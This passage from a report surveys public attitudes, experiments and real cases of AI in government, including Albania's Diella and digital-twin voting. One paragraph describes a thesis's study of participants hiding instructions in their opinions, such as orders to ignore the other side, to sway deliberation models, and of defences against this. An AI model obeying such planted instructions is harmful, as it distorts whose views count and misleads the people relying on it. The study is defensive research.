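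About 37% think AI could decide better than representatives, whom most respondents distrust. Only 3.7% want AI to decide, but that question also let people keep the decision themselves, and most preferred to. Only 12.1% wanted somebody else to decide, and about three in ten of those chose the AI. That is only about 40 people, too few for a firm conclusion, but it suggests that the 3.7% figure underestimates the support an AI might get if the only alternative were a politician. Most countries do not let citizens decide for themselves, except in an occasional referendum.

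The 65.8% is stronger evidence against AI rule, because the question assumed the AI's superiority. It is nearly Sætra's magical box put to the public, and about two-thirds would refuse to let it make the rules. Even more, 70.6%, said that AI should never set a criminal sentence. At least 45% of every demographic group that the Collective Intelligence Project measured agreed that people should make these decisions because they bear the consequences and the AI does not. This argument is about who is entitled to decide, so better technology would not answer it. The remaining third may not want AI to make the rules either, since people can decline to say "never" for many reasons.

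### Experiments on who decides

Unlike a poll, an experiment can change one feature of a decision and measure the difference it makes. In *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making*, Starke and Lünich (2020) ran an online experiment with 572 people in Germany to compare three ways of dividing the European Union's budget among policy areas: politicians decided alone, an AI decided alone, or politicians chose from options that an AI had suggested. They measured whether people thought citizens had a say, the process was sound, and the results would be good.

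People thought citizens had the most say under the existing arrangement, in which politicians decide. They rated the process and the results no differently when politicians used AI suggestions than when they did not. But they tended to see a decision as illegitimate when the AI made it alone and politicians no longer had the final choice.

Haesevoets and colleagues found a similar preference in three UK studies, reported in *How do citizens perceive the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They asked participants how much weight AI should have in public decisions compared with politicians, citizens and human experts. Participants wanted AI to have some weight, but considerably less than any of these groups, and preferred it to advise them instead of deciding by itself. Participants also found AI more suitable for decisions that had little to do with ideology. This distinction resembles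 Sætra's division between goals and means, and would be just as hard to apply to a budget.

*Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) reports an experiment that helps explain why people might accept AI in government at first and turn against it later. In it, 1,201 people in the UK each read a randomly assigned version of three short descriptions of public administration, covering tax, welfare and bail. In one version, human officials did the work. In another, AI did routine parts of it and brought clear benefits. The other versions described the same benefits but added a paragraph about one of three risks: that the state could no longer manage without the AI, that people could not properly challenge its decisions, or that nobody could see how it reached them.

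Reading about the benefits of AI in government raised people's trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71 points. It also raised their sense that they were losing control, from 4.14 to 4.50 on a seven-point scale.

The risks had a much larger effect than the benefits alone. The sense of losing control rose to between 5.36 and 5.43, depending on the risk, and trust fell below its level under human officials. The standardised effects on the sense of losing control were between 0.84 and 0.89, compared with 0.25 for the benefits alone. The share of people who scored above the midpoint on loss of control rose from 45.4% with human officials to 81.6% when the state depended on AI. Roughly two-thirds of those who read about a risk wanted the state to use less AI.

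Wuttke and colleagues call this "failure by success", meaning that AI spreads because it works, and as it spreads, people notice what they have given up. Their experiment supports only part of that account, because it measured people's reactions immediately after they read a short text, not over years of living with the system. The comparison was also uneven, because participants who read about human officials were not told how hard it is to appeal to a tax office or find out why it did something. If they had been, their trust in human officials might have fallen too.

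The experiment concerned AI that works for an elected government. Under full AI rule, all three risks would probably be present at once, and the harm to people's sense of control might be greater, but this is an extrapolation, and there is little research to check it against. In *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes and found people more supportive of AI that helps humans and more sceptical when it seems to replace human judgement. They also noted that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can, was almost absent from the studies. Because most of this research covers limited tools in familiar institutions, it can't show how people would feel about an AI ruler that had already governed another country well for ten years.

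### Votes for AI candidates

A few campaigns have offered voters something like AI in office. None could have given an AI the office itself:

| Campaign | Election | Result | Who would have held office |
|---|---|---|---|
| "AI mayor", Tama City, Japan | Mayor, 2018 and 2022 | Third of three in 2018, with about 9%; lost again in 2022 | Michihito Matsuda |
| Alisa, Russia | President, 2018 | Never a registered candidate | Nobody |
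| SAM, New Zealand | Parliament, planned for 2020 | Never on the ballot | Nobody |
| Synthetic Party, Denmark | Parliament, 2022 | Too few signatures to stand | The party's human candidates |
| AI Steve, UK | Parliament, 2024 | 179 votes, about 0.3% | Steve Endacott |
| VIC, Cheyenne, US | Mayor, 2024 | About 3% in the primary | Victor Miller |

These campaigns had different aims. Alisa was the voice assistant of the Russian technology company Yandex, and its candidacy was mostly an online publicity campaign. SAM was a chatbot that asked New Zealanders for their views. Artists helped found the Synthetic Party, whose chatbot leader drew its programme from the writings of fringe parties. Matsuda put a robot on his posters and promised that AI would make the city's politics fairer. Endacott, a businessman, offered an avatar that would talk to constituents at any hour, and said he would vote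 in Parliament as constituents directed. His plan is closer to Hidalgo's idea of representing citizens through software than to AI rule.

Miller came closest to offering voters government by AI, because he promised to let his chatbot make the decisions. But his supporters were still voting for a human mayor with limited powers, who could have ignored the chatbot whenever he liked and whom voters could have removed at the next election.

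In 2025 a Japanese party, the Path to Rebirth, announced that an AI would become its leader. It had just failed to win any seats in elections for the Tokyo assembly and the upper house of parliament, and its founder had stepped down. The AI would allocate the party's resources but not tell its members what to stand for, and Koki Okumura, a doctoral student, would act on its behalf. Because the announcement came after the elections, the results don't measure support for a party led by AI. Another new Japanese party, Team Mirai, won an upper-house seat that July. Its leader, the AI engineer Takahiro Anno, wanted to use AI to gather public opinion and improve policy while elected people kept making the decisions. This fits the preference for AI assistance found in polls, though one seat could equally reflect Anno's personal appeal.

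Voting for Endacott, unlike answering a poll, meant giving up a vote for a party that might win, so the gap between AI Steve's 0.3% and Rasmussen's 41% doesn't show that people were insincere with pollsters. Independents with little money and no record also usually do badly in British elections, even without an AI avatar. In Tama in 2018, Matsuda finished only a few hundred votes behind the other challenger, who made no promises about AI, while the sitting mayor took about 80%. The robot may have put some voters off and attracted others who wanted to protest or thought it was funny, but the vote totals don't show how large each effect was.

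Researchers could test this better with a survey experiment in which voters choose between two invented candidates with the same party, experience and policies, one of whom promises to follow an AI's decisions. A town could go further and hold a referendum on letting an AI set one local tax, with a fixed date for voting again.

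## What happened when AI was used in government and public debate

No country lets an AI make its binding political decisions. Albania has come closest in name, by giving a chatbot the title of minister. Elsewhere, AI has advised governments, predicted citizens' votes and helped people look for common ground.

### Diella, Albania's AI minister

Diella launched in January 2025 as an assistant on e-Albania, the state's website for public services, where it helped people find forms and obtain official documents. The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) developed it with Microsoft. On 11 September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella as a member of his new cabinet. According to Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025), its main job would be to assess every bid for a public contract, and Rama promised tenders "100% free of corruption". Ministries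 would transfer their procurement decisions to it step by step.

Using a program to award government contracts has some appeal because it could limit officials' ability to steer public money to their friends. But people choose the program's criteria and supply the documents it evaluates, and anyone who controls either can still steer the contract.

Opposition politicians, including Gazmend Bardhi, called the appointment potentially unconstitutional (Particle.news, *Albania Appoints AI ‘Minister’ Diella to Run Public Tenders*). Albania's constitution requires ministers to be eligible for parliament, which is open only to citizens. A week later, Diella's avatar told parliament in a three-minute speech that the constitution speaks of duties and accountability but not "of chromosomes, of flesh or blood" (Semini, 2025, *Albania's AI-generated minister addresses parliament*). It also conceded that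 it has no citizenship. Opposition members banged on their tables, and the session ended after 25 minutes. They boycotted the vote on the cabinet's programme, which passed with 82 votes in the 140-seat parliament. They also said the government would use Diella to hide corruption, but did not explain how.

The presidential decree on the new government made Rama responsible for creating and running Diella, so a human politician answers for what it does, even though Diella has the title.

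Diella has the face and voice of the actor Anila Bisha, who watched the announcement of its cabinet appointment at home. *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) reported that Bisha had signed a contract in December 2024 which, by her account, allowed their use only in the e-Albania assistant and only for one year. She is seeking €1 million from the Council of Ministers, AKSHI, a private company and Rama. The government says her claim has no basis. The case is about personal data, not whether AI can govern, but it shows that responsibility in practice lies with people and organisations, whom Bisha had to sue because she could not sue Diella.

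A criminal investigation has done more damage to the project. In December 2025, Albania's special anti-corruption court ordered measures including house arrest against senior AKSHI officials. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reported that prosecutors accuse officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks. They also suspect that a businessman was kidnapped to make him drop his appeals against more than a dozen of the agency's tenders. Prosecutors have charged the agency's director, its deputy director and two company owners, but had not indicted any of them by August 2026. The allegations are unproven, and the suspect tenders do not include Diella's development.

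Even so, the case exposes a weakness in the plan. AKSHI manages Diella as well as the state's databases and procurement systems, so an AI that judged bids would depend on AKSHI for its software and data. If the allegations are true, Rama had entrusted the work of stopping corruption in tenders to people who were rigging them.

There is no public evidence that Diella has awarded or refused any contract. Charter97 (2026) cited experts at the German Council on Foreign Relations, who said in December 2025 that Diella had made procurement decisions more efficient and impartial. This is hard to reconcile with the government's own timetable. On 17 November 2026, Rama said that Albania was ready to start building its new electronic procurement system, and that Diella was being prepared to help with specifications, cost estimates and the evaluation of bids. He stressed that people would still make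 the decisions, according to *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, a government summary of the event from the Media and Information Agency. The agency's undated notice *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj* gives the economy minister's target for bringing AI into procurement as autumn "next year", apparently 2027.

Rama also said that contracts awarded without competition had fallen from 31% of all procedures in 2012 to 2.4% in 2025. If these figures are right, Albania achieved most of that improvement before Diella existed. Diella's known work is still that of an assistant, not a minister. According to a video message delivered by the avatar and reported in JavaNews.al's *Më pak burokraci* (2026), Diella has had over 3 million interactions and helped with more than 160,000 documents. This may well have saved people a lot of queuing.

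### Advisers in Romania and the United Arab Emirates

In March 2023, Romania's Prime Minister Nicolae Ciucă introduced ION, an AI "honorary adviser" that would collect opinions from social media and from messages people sent to it, and summarise them for the government. Ciucă left office three months later, and no policy is known to have come from ION. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) lists ION among AI representatives that won more attention from the media than from voters, but ION never stood for election.

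The United Arab Emirates announced in June 2025 that its National AI System would become a non-voting, advisory member of the cabinet in January 2026, and would also advise the boards of federal bodies and state companies. Little is publicly known about what the system has recommended or whether ministers have followed its advice, so outsiders cannot judge its record. Since Emirati voters do not elect the cabinet, even excellent advice would not show that AI does better than elected politicians.

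### A digital twin for every voter

In 2018, César Hidalgo proposed augmented democracy, which would replace politicians with a digital twin for each voter. He proposed it because most people have no time to study hundreds of bills. They elect representatives instead, so someone who votes for a party's health policy also gets its tax policy. People would train their twins by answering questions or sharing data such as what they read and what they post on social media. The twin would predict how its owner would vote on each bill, and the owner could treat the prediction as advice or let the twin cast the vote.

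Hidalgo argues that citizens would stay in charge because each would control their own twin. This would be true if they checked its votes, but the plan exists because people lack the time to follow every bill. If most people didn't check, the twins' predictions would determine which laws pass. This would still differ from AI rule, because the twins would be predicting what citizens want and citizens could overrule them. The plan resembles coherent extrapolated volition on a small scale, except that a twin predicts what its owner would choose now, including any mistakes.

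Besides voting, politicians also have to write bills, decide which come first, and make them fit together. Separate votes on each policy would make it harder to fit them together, since a majority could easily vote for lower taxes and then for higher pensions, while a party that promises both at least has to produce a budget.

Gudiño, Umberto Grandi and Hidalgo tested the prediction step in a 2024 article, the first chapter of Gudiño-Rosero's thesis. Their data came from Brazil's 2022 presidential election, when 267 volunteers compared pairs of proposals from a list of 67, all taken from the programmes of Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro. The researchers trained six language models on the choices of half the volunteers and on details such as their age, education, sex, location and political leaning. They then used the models to predict the choices of the other half.

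The best model, LLaMA-2 7B, was right 76.7% of the time, and the next three were right about 70% of the time. Guessing would score 50%. The study also compared the models with a stricter baseline, the "bundle rule", which assumes that left-wing voters always prefer Lula's proposals and conservatives always prefer Bolsonaro's. Across four combinations of voter and proposal, the six models beat this rule in 21 of 24 cases. When left-wing volunteers chose one of Lula's proposals over one he had not made, every model predicted at least 80% of the choices correctly, compared with 71% for the rule. The models also correctly predicted 65% to 77% of choices between two proposals by the same candidate, where the rule makes no prediction.

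The models therefore learned something about people's opinions that party labels miss. But in this test they had only a general description of each person whose choices they predicted, such as a 26-year-old left-wing man from Rio with a master's degree, and none of that person's earlier choices. A real twin would have more information about the particular person it represented, and today's models are much more capable than those of 2024, so the accuracy could be a good deal higher now.

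The models did better at estimating what the whole group wanted. The researchers measured each proposal's win rate, the share of its comparisons that it won, and checked how closely a small sample reproduced the win rates of all 267 people. A random 5% of participants, about 13 people, scored about 30%, where 100% is a perfect match. Adding a model's predictions for some of the other participants raised the score to about 75%. A government could use this method to learn more from a small survey without anyone giving up a vote.

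When twins vote, the kind of error they make matters as much as the number of errors. Suppose 55% of citizens support a bill. If the twins are right 77% of the time for both supporters and opponents, the vote in favour is 0.55 × 0.77 + 0.45 × 0.23, or about 53%, and the bill passes. If they are instead right for 70% of supporters and 85% of opponents, their accuracy is still about 77% overall, but the vote in favour is 0.55 × 0.70 + 0.45 × 0.15, or about 45%, and the bill fails despite having majority support. In the study, all six models predicted left-wing and university-educated participants more accurately than others. Some answers also changed when the researchers reversed the order of the two proposals. Gudiño-Rosero concludes that language models are not ready for a full system of this kind.

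Later in the thesis, Gudiño-Rosero built twins of political parties by creating software agents for 138 Swiss lawmakers from six parties, using their speeches and votes from 2003 to 2023. For each of 12 laws that later went to a popular vote, agents from the same party stated their positions, and another model drafted a short common statement and revised it over five rounds in response to their objections. He then measured how many of the party's internal factions each statement represented. The generated statements often represented more factions than the party's press release did, mainly in left-wing and centrist parties.

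But the same software agents that had stated the positions also rated the common statements and the press releases, and no real lawmaker judged whether the statements were fair. Press releases are also meant to persuade voters, so a party that has decided to oppose a law has little reason to advertise that a third of its members disagree. The twins could help voters find out about such disagreements, which is a more modest use than replacing the party.

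The last part of the thesis deals with sabotage by participants, who can hide instructions to the model in their opinions, such as an order to ignore the other side. Gudiño-Rosero found that the attacks' success depended on how opinion was divided and on the attacker's rhetoric, and tested ways to make models more resistant. Politicians can be misled too, but an attack that works on one copy of a widely used model may work on millions of copies at once.

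### A machine that looks for common ground

AI can also help people deliberate without voting on their behalf. The best-known system is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Members of a group write down their opinions on a question. One language model drafts several statements that the group might share, and another predicts how strongly each member would endorse each statement. A simulated vote based on these predictions picks a winner, which the members criticise and the machine then revises.

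In 2024, Tessler and colleagues reported experiments with 5,734 people in the UK. Participants preferred statements written by an AI to those written by human mediators about 56% of the time, and rated the AI's statements clearer and less biased. The AI's statements also took account of dissenting opinions instead of just repeating the majority's. Group members' views moved closer together, and *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) describes the same effect in a citizens' assembly.

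The preference of 56% to 44% is clear but not large, and the human mediators were ordinary participants picked at random. Professional mediators might have done better, but they could not have mediated for thousands of groups at once, which is the machine's main advantage.

It is harder to say whether agreement is the right goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's objection that a system built to maximise consensus may conflict with Habermas's own idea of deliberation, in which people reason freely and do not have to agree. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* raises the more practical problem that statements can win high average approval while ignoring the same minority every time. It looks for voting rules that guarantee minorities some influence in every discussion.

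One way to reduce both problems is to give the AI a smaller task. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) suggests that it could report where a group agrees and where it disagrees, and leave the disagreements to a vote or negotiation. This would help a parliament or a citizens' assembly, but it wouldn't make it easier to decide what to do when people still disagree, which is the hardest part of politics.

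### Losing a vote, and sending an AI to the meeting

A government has to make decisions that some people hate, and democracies depend on most of the losers accepting them. Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, tested whether AI could make such decisions easier to accept. Their 181 American participants voted on three proposals, including a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour. About half had first discussed their lives and opinions with an AI interviewer, in a session designed to last 45 minutes. About half saw a display in which they could hear other people explain the experiences behind their views. Every participant was then told that the decision had gone against their vote.

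People who saw the display trusted the decision more, by 0.71 standard deviations, and felt they understood it better, by 0.77. Their willingness to comply also rose, but by only 0.34, and the evidence was weaker. They did not change their minds about the policies. The interview made people feel more heard, but it also seemed to make losing harder to accept, since the display raised trust by only about 0.18 among those who had been interviewed. Perhaps people who have spent most of an hour explaining their views expect to affect the decision.

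To study people on the losing side, the researchers made every participant lose by choosing profiles for the display that made opinion appear to be against them. The display therefore raised trust in a result that had been fixed in advance. A government could use the same tool to win consent for decisions that did not deserve it.

All these systems still demand time from the people who take part. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that AI can speed up the mediator but not the participants, who must keep reading and writing, and proposes sending AI representatives instead. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tried this with 746 Americans, who had to divide a budget among four priorities in AI safety. Each person went through three processes, in random order, and rated their satisfaction out of ten:

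| Process | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|
| Taking part in the discussion themselves, with four AI agents | 7.6 |
| Being interviewed by an AI agent that then spoke for them | 6.9 |
| Being interviewed by a single AI that wrote the policy alone | 6.1 |

On this scale, an AI representative closed about half the gap between the single AI and direct discussion. On a longer questionnaire it closed 68% of the gap, and people rated its fairness about the same as that of direct discussion. The single AI is the closest thing in these experiments to a ruler that consults people and then decides, and participants liked it least. But in "direct discussion" participants talked to machines, not to other citizens. They split evenly when asked to compare AI representatives with a discussion among humans, which they had not tried.

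Representation by AI also creates new inequalities. In 5,947 discussions among simulated people, agents had more influence on the final budget if they were instructed to write longer messages or be less cooperative. Agents that spoke later or were based on Anthropic's Claude also had more influence. Loud people already dominate many meetings, and limits on message length are easier to enforce on software than on people. It would be harder to stop people from gaining influence by paying for a better model. Four-fifths of the human participants were at least moderately worried that somebody would manipulate such a system.

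People who sign up for a study of AI may also be unusually willing to deal with it. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, asked 1,850 people in Germany about deliberation in which either AI or humans did jobs such as summarising arguments and checking facts. The descriptions were otherwise almost identical. Willingness to take part was 47.4% when humans did these jobs and 40.0% when AI did, and the share who expected good deliberation was 56.9% with humans and 47.5% with AI. Among those who showed no interest in at least one AI version, 45% gave distrust or fear of AI as a reason.

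These respondents only read descriptions, and some might have changed their minds after trying the Habermas Machine. But people who dislike the sound of a meeting do not attend it. Both findings can be true, because people who use AI mediation may like it while those who distrust AI stay away. The common ground that the machine finds would then leave out the views of those who stayed away, even if it treated every participant fairly.

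### Why AI rule remains untested

None of the experiments gave an AI any power over the people taking part. Nobody's wages changed after Fulay's votes, and nobody received money from Anthis's budget. Participants therefore had little reason to lie, lobby or resist, but they would have reason to if an AI were setting their taxes. The studies also lasted hours or days, whereas a government has to deal with the consequences of its earlier decisions.

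Albania may provide better evidence if it does let AI evaluate bids. It could randomly assign comparable contracts to human officials or AI, then compare the prices paid, the number of bidders, and how many appeals succeeded. Good results would be a strong reason to use AI in procurement. But they would only show how well AI does an official's job, since elected politicians would still decide whether to build a road, for example, and could switch the system off if they disliked its evaluations.
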